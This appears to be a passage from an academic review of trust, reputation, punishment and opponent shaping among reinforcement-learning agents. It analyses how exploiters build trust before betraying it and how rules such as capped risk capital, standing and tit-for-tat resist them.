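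In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had two Q-learners take turns as truster and trustee. The truster could send 1 unit, which tripled, and the trustee could return half or nothing. At first, trustees learned to betray and trusters learned not to invest. After about a hundred rounds, trustees no longer gained from betrayal because there was little left to take. They began to reciprocate and trusters began to invest again, each reinforcing the other. In the end, trusters invested if the trustee had reciprocated and didn't if it had betrayed.

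This happened only when the agents learned slowly and gave future rewards a high weight. Fast learners forgot what they had learned in earlier rounds, and short-sighted ones had no reason to give up the gain from betrayal. Frequent random actions also reduced trust. Recovery was easier than it would often be because the design let the truster see what the trustee had chosen even in rounds when the truster invested nothing. A trustee could therefore show that it had reformed before the truster risked any money.

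Pairs of Q-learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma also cooperated most when they learned slowly and looked far ahead, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026). Near the boundary between cooperation and defection, one learner often earned noticeably more than the other.

Trust is much weaker when partners keep changing. In *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) randomly matched 240 learning investors with 120 learning trustees for 12,000 rounds. An investor risked 1 unit and got back half of a multiplied sum if the trustee honoured the investment. Even with the most favourable payoffs, trustees honoured an investment in no more than 21% of interactions. At moderate and high multipliers, this share peaked at 9% to 19% soon after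 round 3,000, then fell to 4% to 13%. In runs of 36,000 rounds, it kept falling at two of the three settings tested and recovered late at the third.

Trustees probably met the same investor too rarely for future rewards to make honouring an investment worthwhile. Each investor met a given trustee only about once in 120 rounds, and even the more patient trustees, with a discount factor of 0.95, would value a reward that far away at 0.2% of its present worth. Betrayal gained them only about 21% in the settings studied most closely, but for honouring to be worthwhile, they would still have had to value rewards at the next meeting at about 17% of their present worth. Trustees in fact honoured about half of the investments they received.

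Investors that weighed gains and losses equally also invested too rarely. With a multiplier of about 5.4, they needed trustees to honour their trust 37% of the time to break even, and trustees did so 47% of the time. These investors would have gained by investing in every round but invested in only about a third. Most of the successful trust came from investors that Guo and colleagues had designed to count losses at half their value.

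### Trusting or checking

An agent that can inspect its partner's behaviour may still prefer not to, because checking takes effort. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, and applies this definition to users of AI systems and the companies that create them. A creator chooses between a safe system, which costs 0.5 more to make, and an unsafe one, which risks a penalty. A user gains 4 from each round with a safe system and, in the simulations, loses 0.8 from each round with an unsafe one.

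Some users always adopt the system and some never do. Others check it in every round and stop using it if it is unsafe. A trusting user checks until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, and then checks only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe system, a trusting user makes 4.75 checks on average instead of 10.

Bashir and colleagues found three stable long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, and safe systems that many people use. The second requires that unsafe systems still benefit their users somewhat. In simulations where users and creators copied successful strategies, systems became safe when checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly. When each check reduced the payoff by 0.5, users stopped checking once systems were safe, creators began making unsafe ones, users started checking again, and the cycle repeated. When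 the reduction was 1, creators turned to unsafe systems and users stopped using them. The penalty in these simulations was only 0.1, far less than creators lost by making systems safe, so safety depended mostly on users' checks.

Q-learning populations stayed safe at higher costs. At a cost of 1, enough users still checked occasionally to keep creators making safe systems, and safety collapsed only at a cost of 2. Slower learning helped, as in the 2023 experiments. More exploration also helped, although it had harmed trust between two learners. In a population, exploration keeps some users checking when most have stopped. When 10% of choices were random instead of 1%, 56% of creators still made safe systems at a cost of 2.

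Creators in this model choose a safe or an unsafe system for all ten rounds, so they cannot offer a safe system for three rounds and then switch to an unsafe one. If they could, a trusting user would use the unsafe system for about three and a half of the remaining seven rounds, until it noticed the change or the rounds ran out.

### Building trust in order to betray

The truster trained by Nobandegani and colleagues began with a uniform prior, which treats every honouring rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After h honoured rounds and b betrayals, the estimate under such a prior is

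(h + 1)/(h + b + 2)

After eight honoured rounds, the truster's estimate of the probability that the trustee will honour the next one is 9/10. If the trustee then betrays every time, the estimate is still 9/22, or about 0.41, after twelve betrayals, and it falls below 0.4 only after the thirteenth. A truster that stops trusting only when the estimate is below 0.4 therefore loses its stake thirteen times in a row.

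Over these 21 rounds the trustee collects 340, compared with 210 if it had always honoured the truster's trust. The truster collects 80, 4 less than if it had never invested. The later betrayal is worse when the trustee behaves honestly for longer first, because each extra honoured round lets it betray the truster 1.5 more times on average.

The trustee can do better still by never losing the truster's trust. If it honours just over 40% of rounds, the truster's estimate stays above the 0.4 threshold indefinitely. The trustee then averages nearly 16 a round, while the truster averages just over 4, about the same as its outside option. Better prediction would not help the truster, because its estimate is already perfectly accurate. The 0.625 threshold assumed that a betrayal would end trust, but a truster that only compares its estimate with 0.4 does not threaten to end trust after a betrayal.

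In online markets, an agent can cooperate until it is highly trusted and then cheat, which *Rational Trust Modeling* (2017) calls a "lag" attack. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes dishonest reviewers doing the same, and warns that trust models may be vulnerable if they assume that behaviour is constant. In economics, *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) analyses a patient seller that builds a good reputation with a succession of buyers and then exploits it. Every type of seller in that model is tempted to cheat, so buyers can't protect themselves by looking for a type that isn't.

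### Quicker to lose trust, quicker to forget

The simplest remedy is to let trust fall faster than it rises. If each betrayal counts as three, the truster in the example stops investing after five betrayals instead of thirteen, so it loses less if the trustee suddenly starts betraying it. The trustee must also honour at least two rounds in three to keep the truster's trust, which raises the truster's average from 4 to 6.7 and gives it a larger share of the gains.

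The drawback is that the truster turns away partners it would gain from trusting. A partner that honours trust 60% of the time would earn it an average of 6 a round, but the truster's biased estimate of that rate settles at one third, so it keeps its 4. Honest mistakes also do more damage. If one betrayal ends trust for good and a well-meaning trustee errs in 5% of rounds, trust lasts 20 rounds on average, after which the truster gets 4 a round instead of 9.5.

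When both agents can retaliate, a mistake can start a cycle of retaliation. If one of two tit-for-tat players in the running example defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts the pattern, and each averages 1.5 instead of 2 during that time. Rules that sharply reduce trust carry the same risk, because each agent's withdrawal looks like a new betrayal to the other.

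A second remedy discounts old evidence. In the model by Guo and colleagues, an investor updates its trust T in a trustee after each investment by

T ← (1 − η)T + ηx

where x is 1 if the trustee honoured and 0 if it betrayed. This limits how much trust a long record can buy. With their value of η, 0.05, a trustee with a perfect record can betray 18 times before T falls below 0.4, however long that record is. With η at 0.2, it can do so only five times.

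But a short memory makes the estimate unsteady. With η at 0.2, two betrayals in a row lower an estimate of 0.6 to 0.38. A partner that honours 60% of rounds is still worth trusting, but it has a 16% chance of betraying in both of any two consecutive rounds.

Forgetting also lets a trustee repair its record with only a few honest rounds. *DGTEN* (2025), a system for evaluating trust in networks, includes tests against "on-off" attacks, in which an agent alternates between honest and dishonest behaviour. With η at 0.2, a trustee that honours every second round keeps the estimate between 0.44 and 0.56, so the truster never stops investing. The trustee averages 15 a round and the truster 5. By Chelărescu's measure the truster is not exploited, but it gets only a quarter of the 20 that each round produces.

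### Staking only what cooperation has earned

Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, limit what an agent can lose instead of trying to judge its partner more accurately. Their method, ARCTIC, keeps an account of risk capital, ε, which is the amount the agent is willing to lose. The agent acts as if its partner were an adversary with probability 1 − ε and someone who rewards cooperation with probability ε. After each round it updates the account:

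ε ← min(ε + E[u] − v, 1)

E[u] is the average payoff the agent's policy earned against the partner's behaviour, and v is the payoff the agent could have secured whatever the partner did. Payoffs range from 0 to 1. Cooperation that benefits the agent adds capital, and exploitation uses it up.

A simplified version for the trust game shows how this differs from counting. Each honoured investment earns the truster 6 more than keeping, and each betrayal loses it 4. With no upper limit, a starting allowance of 4 grows to 52 after eight honoured rounds, enough for exactly thirteen betrayals. The counting truster in effect risks all its past winnings. If the allowance is capped at 10, the range of the truster's payoffs, it covers only two full betrayals, and the rest of the winnings are safe.

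| Truster's rule | Betrayals it accepts after eight honoured rounds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count all rounds equally | 13 | Past honesty pays for later betrayal |
| Count each betrayal as three | 5 | Rejects some partners worth trusting |
| Replace a fifth of the estimate each round (starting at 0.5) | 4 | Reacts to chance, and forgives on-off cheating |
| Risk at most 10 of past gains | 2 | Needs some capital to begin |
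| Stop for good after one | 1 | A single mistake ends cooperation |

Roman and colleagues proved that perfect safety and full cooperation are incompatible, since a partner might defect against any cooperative move. But an agent that accepts a small risk can increase its cooperation quickly. If the return on each stake equals the amount at risk, the agent can multiply its probability of cooperating by about 1.6 each round. Starting from a risk of 1%, it could reach full cooperation in about ten rounds.

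Trained neural-network agents then played 100 rounds. Mutual defection earned 25 in both games, while mutual cooperation earned 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the stag hunt. The cooperation-seeking agent in the table had learned to expect partners to reward cooperation.

| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, own kind | Prisoner's Dilemma, defector | Stag hunt, own kind | Stag hunt, defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
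| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Cooperation-seeking | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, no starting capital | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, full starting capital | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

ARCTIC lost almost nothing to defectors, but two cautious agents took a long time to trust each other. Starting with full capital lowered the score against a defector by less than 0.3 points and raised the score between two ARCTIC agents by 11 points in one game and 46 in the other. The case for some initial generosity is even stronger in the trust game, because a truster that never invests always gets exactly 4 and so would never have any capital to stake. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cautious agent still gains capital whenever its partner happens to cooperate.

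The method requires knowing v, which is hard to calculate in a game like Cleanup. Roman and colleagues also point out that the method does not secure a fair share.

### Many partners, some of them unreliable

An agent with many partners has to decide which of them to rely on. Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Sixteen agents on a grid exchange values with their neighbours and try to agree on the correct value, 1. Unreliable agents always send 0. At each step, a reliable agent adopts a value picked at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusts. It can then start or stop trusting one neighbour, and it learns which of these changes to make by Q-learning.

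These agents reached the correct value more often than agents that trusted everyone, and the advantage persisted in larger networks of up to 100 agents. But they often distrusted reliable neighbours, trust was rarely mutual, and many agents preferred their own value to anyone else's.

The reward may be partly responsible. An agent gets +1 if it and all its neighbours hold the correct value, and −1 otherwise. Taken literally, this rule gives an agent next to an unreliable one −1 at every step whatever it does, so it cannot learn from its reward to ignore that neighbour. Some of the improvement may have come from listening to fewer neighbours rather than to better ones. The unreliable agents also had nothing to gain, so Fung and colleagues tested whether agents can cope with faulty partners but did not test resistance to partners that earn their trust in order to cheat them.

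*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents a package of twenty environments that provide a more direct setting for such tests. Agents cooperate to create value and compete to divide it, choosing how much to cooperate on a continuous scale. One group of environments models trust in two layers: immediate trust, which responds to recent behaviour, and reputation, which changes more gradually. Trust falls three times as readily as it rises, much like the rule that counts each betrayal as three.

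Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms in every environment, with seven random starts for each combination of algorithm, environment and reward setting. They also compared four environments with the histories of real business relationships. The match scores ranged from 81.7% for the Renault-Nissan alliance to 98.3% for Samsung and Sony's joint production of LCD screens. These scores support the realism of the models but do not measure whether a learner using the trust rule avoids exploitation. The rule is also part of the environment, so agents learn to act under it instead of learning how much to trust.

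### When the partner is still learning

All these rules use past behaviour to predict future behaviour, which works best if the partner's policy stays the same. A learning partner can honour a hundred investments while it is still finding out how much reward betrayal brings, then change its policy after one exploratory betrayal earns it 20. Before then, its record would look no different from that of a partner that will keep honouring investments. A truster that looks only for signs of a deliberate attack would miss this risk, because the partner may not have planned to deceive anyone.

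The opposite change is just as hard to notice, because a truster that has stopped investing gets no new evidence of whether its partner has since learned to honour trust. The truster can test the partner by investing at random in 5% of rounds. It loses 0.2 a round on average if the partner still betrays, and could restore a gain of 6 a round if the partner has changed. A partner that knows about the tests can honour a few of them to regain trust, then betray again.

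Finding a reliable partner can also involve losses. Suppose one stranger in ten always honours trust and the rest always betray it. A truster with a uniform prior drops each betrayer after a single loss, and on average meets nine betrayers before finding a reliable partner. It loses 36 in total, which it recovers in six rounds with that partner. Reports from agents that have already dealt with these strangers could prevent some of these losses, if the reports are honest. Without such reports, the truster has to learn from its own losses, and may have to do so again whenever a partner's policy changes.

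## Reputation and the choice of partners

In the trust game, each new truster loses 4 to an agent that always betrays. Twenty trusters who meet it in turn lose 80 in total, but only 4 if the first victim's report reaches the other nineteen and they believe it. Reputation can therefore protect an agent at its first meeting with an exploiter, which trust based on its own experience cannot do. Reputation can also give an agent a reason to treat a partner well even if the two will never meet again, because other agents may return the favour. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, it relies on a group's collective memory, whereas direct reciprocity relies on each agent's own memory.

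### Scoring and standing

The simplest form of reputation is an image score, which rises when an agent cooperates and falls when it defects, whoever its partner was. Suppose agents in the running example meet a new partner every round and see only that partner's last action. A partner is "good" if it cooperated and "bad" if it defected. A share d of the agents discriminate, cooperating with good partners and defecting on bad ones.

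Now suppose an agent meets a partner with a bad score. Cooperating lowers its own reward by 1, but it also gives the agent a good score, which makes the next partner more likely to cooperate. That cooperation is worth 2, so cooperating is better when

2γd > 1

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this holds when more than 56% of agents discriminate. The condition does not depend on the current partner's score, so an agent does best to cooperate with everyone, including known defectors, if it holds, and with nobody if it fails. Discriminating never does better than both alternatives, so agents have no reason to keep doing it, and defectors go unpunished. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes the same problem, in which refusing to help defectors harms an agent's own reputation, but helping them undermines the discrimination that cooperation depends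 on.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) mentions a model in which a generous form of scoring does sustain cooperation. In the running example, if all agents discriminated but forgave a bad score 44% of the time, cooperating and defecting would yield the same payoff, so agents would at least lose nothing by discriminating.

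Sugden's standing rule avoids this problem. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains that everyone starts in good standing and loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone who lacks it. Defecting on a known defector then saves 1 and doesn't reduce later payoffs. A stricter rule, stern judging, also gives a bad reputation to anyone who cooperates with a partner who has one.

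| Agent's action | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Defects on a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperates with a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad |
| Defects on a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |

An observer applying standing or stern judging has to know whom a refusal was aimed at, because both exploiters and agents protecting themselves from exploiters defect. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* calls a rule first-order if it uses only the action, and second-order if it also uses the recipient's reputation. That reputation depends on how the recipient treated someone else, so observers need shared labels or a long common history.

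When agents judge each other's reputations privately, disagreements spread. Suppose A believes B is bad and defects on it. C, who believes B is good, then considers A bad and defects on A. D, who still thinks well of A, then considers C bad. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Hilbe and colleagues, in which the most successful rules could lose their stability once agents judged privately from noisy observations.

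### Choosing whom to play with

An agent that can choose its partners does not have to punish an exploiter, because it can leave. The rule of leaving after a partner defects is called Out-for-Tat. In the simulations in *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), learners discovered both this rule and tit-for-tat on their own.

If the news does not spread, however, the exploiter moves on to the next victim. Suppose strangers in the running example defect on an exploiter if they have heard about its past exploitation, and otherwise cooperate. If the news reaches a share r of its next partners, the exploiter averages 3 − 2r a round. A steady cooperator gets 2, so exploitation yields less than cooperation only when more than half of the next partners know.

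Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, made everyone's last action public. In each round, every agent chose a partner, who could not refuse, and the two played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The agents were Q-learners that learned only from their own payoffs. With random matching, they quickly learned to defect. When they could choose, they went through four phases:

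1. The agents learned to defect, because they did not yet know how to choose partners.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, and mostly defected on them.
3. After about 5,000 episodes, the chosen partners began to retaliate. Exploitation fell, and by episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was the most common outcome.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents played something like tit-for-tat, and cooperation was stable.

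In the second phase, a good reputation made an agent a target for exploiters. A cooperator gets 0 from a defector, less than the 1 it would get if both defected, so the freedom to choose partners led to thousands of episodes of exploitation that random matching would have prevented. Losing partners cannot have stopped exploitation by itself, because an exploiter could still force one game a round on a partner of its choice, so retaliation also had to make that game unprofitable.

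As with image scoring, tit-for-tat agents hurt their own reputations by punishing defectors. Their last action was then a defection, so others chose them less often. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and for a time earned the most, while the tit-for-tat agents kept the defectors in check.

### How much agents should see

Agents can learn to cooperate without every game being public. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues began with agents that remembered only how each partner had last treated them. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when both players in a game, not just the one that had chosen the other, learned from it whom to choose. When one randomly picked agent also watched each game, mutual cooperation exceeded 90% in a population of 30.

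With one observer per game, each agent learns about roughly twice as many agents as it would from its own games alone. It plays about two games a round, one with the partner it chooses and on average one with an agent that chooses it. It also watches about one game between two others.

More information can also help exploiters. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) gave 32 learners a choice of partners and showed them each candidate's last one, five or ten actions. Cooperation ended at similar levels but took longer to develop when the records were longer. An exploiter that saw one cooperative action could not tell whether the candidate would retaliate, but ten in a row more likely came from an unconditional cooperator, which it could exploit safely.

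Revealing identities reduced cooperation more. When agents could see one past action and their partner's identity, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Son and colleagues explain that a defector had to learn to exploit only one target, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against each of several defectors separately. When agents could see the partner's identity and five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation recovered to above 50%.

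### A sound rule that learners did not use

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested reputation without partner choice. Ten Q-learners met at random in a game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 5. A central system applied stern judging to every encounter, and each learner saw its partner's label before acting. Models in which agents copy their more successful peers predict 70% to 75% cooperation under these conditions. The learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a rule that labelled everyone bad. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

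A good label brings an agent no benefit if nobody responds to it, so universal defection remains an equilibrium. Stern judging turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a stag hunt, and the learners settled on the worse outcome.

One of the two repairs tried in the 2021 study was to add agents with a fixed policy of cooperating only with good partners. Once these made up 20% of the population, the learners reliably began to cooperate. The condition derived earlier gives almost the same figure. With a benefit of 5 instead of 2, earning a good label brings a net gain when just over 20% of agents respond to it.

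The other repair was an introspective reward, which mixed an agent's actual payoff with what its policy would earn against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, because some agents learned to cooperate only with partners labelled good and others only with partners labelled bad. With both repairs, cooperation reached at least 90% even when only one agent in twenty was fixed. But the introspective reward changes what an agent is trained to maximise, so a designer cannot count on it in an agent that someone else has built to exploit others.

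In a harder version, a randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter and received nothing for doing so, and the learners defected. Making half the population fixed reciprocators raised the learners' cooperation only to 30%, but adding introspection raised it to 80%. In three-quarters of cases the learners settled on image scoring, the rule that is fragile in theory. The rule may have survived because the fixed agents kept discriminating whether or not doing so benefited them.

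### Learning to judge others

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a reason to judge well. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), places 400 agents on a grid, where each plays with its four neighbours. An agent has one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for rating its neighbours. Its reputation P, between 0 and 1, is a running average of the ratings it receives, and it learns from

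r × [β + (1 − β)P]

where r is its reward from the game. In the main tests β appears to have been 0.6, so an agent with the worst reputation learned from only 60% of its reward. A lone defector that got 1.3 from each cooperator would then learn from 0.78, less than the 1 that a cooperator with a perfect reputation would learn from. Oddly, when r is negative, a good reputation makes the loss larger.

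The rating policy learns much as LIO's incentive function does, from the rewards that follow once the neighbours have adapted to the ratings. An agent is also penalised for disagreeing with other raters. The published objective sums the differences between the reward from each neighbour and the average. That sum is always zero, so the actual program presumably treats neighbours one at a time.

Ren and colleagues set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1, for mutual defection at 0 and for cooperating with a defector at −0.33. They varied T, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. On this scale the running example is much harsher, with T at 2 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector at −1. The table gives the share of cooperative actions after training.

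| Method | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Fixed image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Fixed standing rule | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Fixed stern judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LR2, with 10% of agents ignoring reputation | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LR2 barely improved on image scoring and did worse than the standing rule at the two highest temptations. Learning to judge spares the designer from choosing a rule, but these results do not show that it finds a better one. Cooperation also fell with more neighbours, from 0.97 with three to 0.01 with eight at a T of 1.30.

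Most of LR2's effect in harder dilemmas comes from changing the reward. In a game with T at 1.3 and a payoff of −0.3 for the exploited cooperator, agents that could see reputations but learned from their ordinary rewards did not cooperate at all, while LR2 agents reached a cooperation level of 0.98. The last row of the table is therefore the most important for exploitation, because its "adversarial" agents simply learned from the game's ordinary rewards. When they made up 30% of the population, cooperation disappeared at every temptation tested.

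### Punishment compared with reputation

An exploiter with a bad reputation loses future partners or their cooperation. Punishment lowers the exploiter's reward directly, but it usually lowers the punisher's reward too, so each agent has an incentive to leave punishment to others. Dasgupta and Musolesi compared reputation and punishment in groups of five learners that played ten rounds with each partner. Reputation rose by 1 for cooperating and fell by 1 for defecting. It rose by 2 for punishing a defector and fell by 3 for punishing a cooperator. Depending on the group, agents could punish their own partners (direct punishment), strangers (third-party punishment), or both. The researchers ran each version with and without a choice of partners.

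When punishing a defector left the punisher with a net loss of 3, no agent learned to punish, and every group ended in defection. A better reputation and the chance of being chosen more often did not make up for the loss. When punishing instead brought a net gain of 2, every group learned to cooperate. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and learned fastest. Groups with direct punishment and partner choice cooperated slightly less but earned the highest total reward, because they lost less reward to punishment. A separate test with reputation but neither punishment nor partner choice ended in defection.

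The failure with costly punishment conflicts with the 2019 result, in which partner choice was enough without any punishment. The 2019 agents played one round per choice and saw only the last action, while the agents that could punish had long pairings and a cumulative score. They also sometimes punished at random while exploring. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

### When agents are unsure what cooperation is worth

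A reputation rule also assumes that agents know when they ought to cooperate. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, had pairs of learners decide whether to put 4 coins into a pot, which the game multiplied by a factor f and split equally. With f at 1.5, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With f at 3.5, contributing is best for each agent whatever the other does, and with f at 0.5, contributing makes the pair poorer. The learners saw f with random error, whose standard deviation of 2 was as large as the gap between 1.5 and 3.5.

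| Cooperation rate | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| f known exactly | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| f uncertain | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Uncertain, with reputation | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uncertain, with introspective reward | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Uncertain, with both | 0.49 | 0.83 |

The 0.78 in the first row is surprising because defection is dominant at an f of 1.5. Orzan and colleagues suggest that training on many games where cooperation pays may have carried over. Reputation restored only part of the cooperation lost to uncertainty. Adding fixed agents that followed the reputation rule raised cooperation more. When they made up 90% of the population, cooperation reached 0.98 at an f of 1.5, but it also rose to 0.45 at an f of 0.5, where contributing wastes coins.

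### Gossip among language models

Language models can pass on reputations in ordinary words. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built ALIGN, a system in which self-interested agents share open-ended gossip and use it to judge one another and decide whom to help. Gossip consistently increased indirect reciprocity, and the agents identified and ostracised defectors that joined the group. Models with stronger reasoning cooperated more in line with their incentives, while chat models often cooperated even when it did not benefit them, which would make them easier to exploit. A broader comparison, discussed later, found reputation much less effective among language models.

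### Attacks on a reputation system

Gossip helps only if it is accurate. Dasgupta and Musolesi assume that reputations are complete, honest and public. In the experiments with Q-learners, agents likewise see either true records or labels that are very rarely wrong. The best-known attacks on reputation therefore remain mostly untested with learning agents.

An agent that competes to be chosen can gain by making false reports about its rivals. The usual defence is to combine several reports. If errors are independent and each report is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only 16% of the time. LR2 comes closest to testing this, because its agents choose ratings that serve their own interests. But its penalty for disagreement discourages agents from lying alone, and would not stop a group from telling the same lie.

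An exploiter with a ruined reputation can also return under a new identity. In the running example, it gains 1 more than an honest agent in each round until others find it out. If that takes m rounds, a fee for each new identity deters the exploiter only if the fee exceeds m. Honest newcomers have to pay the fee too. The alternative is to distrust all newcomers, which also hurts the honest ones. ALIGN's tests cover defectors that enter a group, but not expelled defectors that return under new names.

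Accomplices can inflate each other's reputations without making false reports. Two of them can cooperate with each other nine times, earning 2 each time, and then each exploit an outsider, and their records will truthfully show 90% cooperation. Counting how many different partners vouch for an agent makes this harder, unless one owner can easily create many identities. None of the experiments described here included accomplices.

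Finally, an agent can behave well until the prize is large, then defect. Suppose one round of the running example has stakes k times the usual size, so defecting gains k. If a single defection ruins an agent's reputation for good, the agent loses 1 in every later round, which totals 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. Reputation then deters defection only if k is below 9. If others see only the last action, the agent can restore its record by cooperating once with a partner that defects on it. The agent loses 2 in the next round by doing this, or 1.8 after discounting, so it gains overall from defecting if k exceeds 1.8.

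Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that the 2019 study did not explore this kind of behaviour, although its one-action record encourages it. With a longer record, agents would lose more by cheating, but exploiters would also find the unconditional cooperators more easily, as Son and colleagues observed. Agents could instead limit the stakes to what a partner's reputation is worth to that partner, and require a deposit or a binding contract for anything larger.

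## Policies that influence how others learn

Reputation protects an agent only if others hear about the exploiter, and a contract protects it only if someone enforces the terms. An agent with neither protection can still make exploitation unprofitable by how it responds, so that a partner learning from its own rewards learns to cooperate. Tit-for-tat is the simplest policy that does this. More recent methods, called opponent shaping, choose actions for their effect on how another agent learns. These methods have produced agents that resist exploitation, but also some of the most effective exploiters.

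### What tit-for-tat achieves

In the running example, a partner that defects against tit-for-tat gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, when tit-for-tat copies the defection. Neither amount depends on what the partner does next, so cooperating is better for any γ above one half.

A good defence should cooperate with cooperators and suffer no lasting loss to defectors. Tit-for-tat does both, whereas always cooperating or always defecting achieves only one. Tit-for-tat earns 2 a round with a steady cooperator. With a steady defector it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so it loses 1 in total compared with defecting throughout. A partner cannot increase this loss by occasionally cooperating to win back tit-for-tat's cooperation. To exploit tit-for-tat again, the partner must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which gives tit-for-tat 3.

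### Why independent learners miss it

Independent learners adjust their policies as if their partner's policy were fixed. At the start of training, the partner acts at random, so its next move doesn't depend on what the agent does now. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and earns nothing in return, so both agents learn to defect. Retaliation helps mainly by changing what the partner learns, but an independent learner's update doesn't include that effect.

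Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of independent learners on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, after subtracting 3 from each of the running example's payoffs. With the 3 added back, the agents averaged 1.02 a round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. Some independent learners do avoid mutual defection. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, cite a 2023 result in which Q-learners with optimistic initial estimates, playing against themselves, learned the strategy win-stay, lose-shift.

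### Choosing a learning rule

Someone who releases an agent that will go on learning chooses a learning rule, not a policy. We can treat this choice as a game of its own, in which each designer picks a rule and receives the long-run average reward of the resulting agent. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two rules and V₁ is the first agent's average reward, the condition for the first designer is

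V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for every alternative rule σ₁′

and the second designer's condition is the same with the roles reversed. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2003. It is a stricter standard than having two learners settle on an equilibrium of the original game, because a designer might still gain by releasing a different kind of learner.

Learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) is designed to reach a learning equilibrium with a high total reward. An L-TFT agent trains one policy to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards and a punishment policy to minimise its partner's reward. It also keeps two models of the partner, a cooperative model that assumes the partner is learning to maximise the sum and another that can fit any behaviour. After each episode, the agent compares how well the two models explain the partner's recent actions. If the cooperative model fits clearly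 worse, the agent uses its punishment policy for one episode. It announces the punishment so that another L-TFT agent will not mistake it for a defection and retaliate.

Pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coin. L-TFT agents also punished a purely selfish learner, but this greatly reduced their own reward. The hardest test was an exploiter that simulated L-TFT's check and defected only when it expected to go unpunished. In long runs, this exploiter eventually cooperated.

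The exploiter did better over short periods. In the first 4,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged 2.02 (in the running example's units) against a lenient L-TFT agent, which got 1.59. A stricter agent got 2.09 against the same exploiter and held it to 1.19. But two strict agents averaged only 1.72 and 1.80 with each other, probably because they punished each other by mistake, while two lenient agents averaged 1.89 each. L-TFT also requires each agent to know the other's rewards and both designers to agree on what counts as a good joint outcome.

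### Looking one step ahead

Foerster and colleagues took a more direct approach with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the method that began opponent shaping. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner will take one ordinary learning step, and chooses its own policy to do well after that step. With θ₁ and θ₂ for the two policies, it maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

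Here η is the partner's learning rate and ∇₂ is the direction in which changing θ₂ raises a return most. For small steps, this adds the following term to the agent's usual update:

η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

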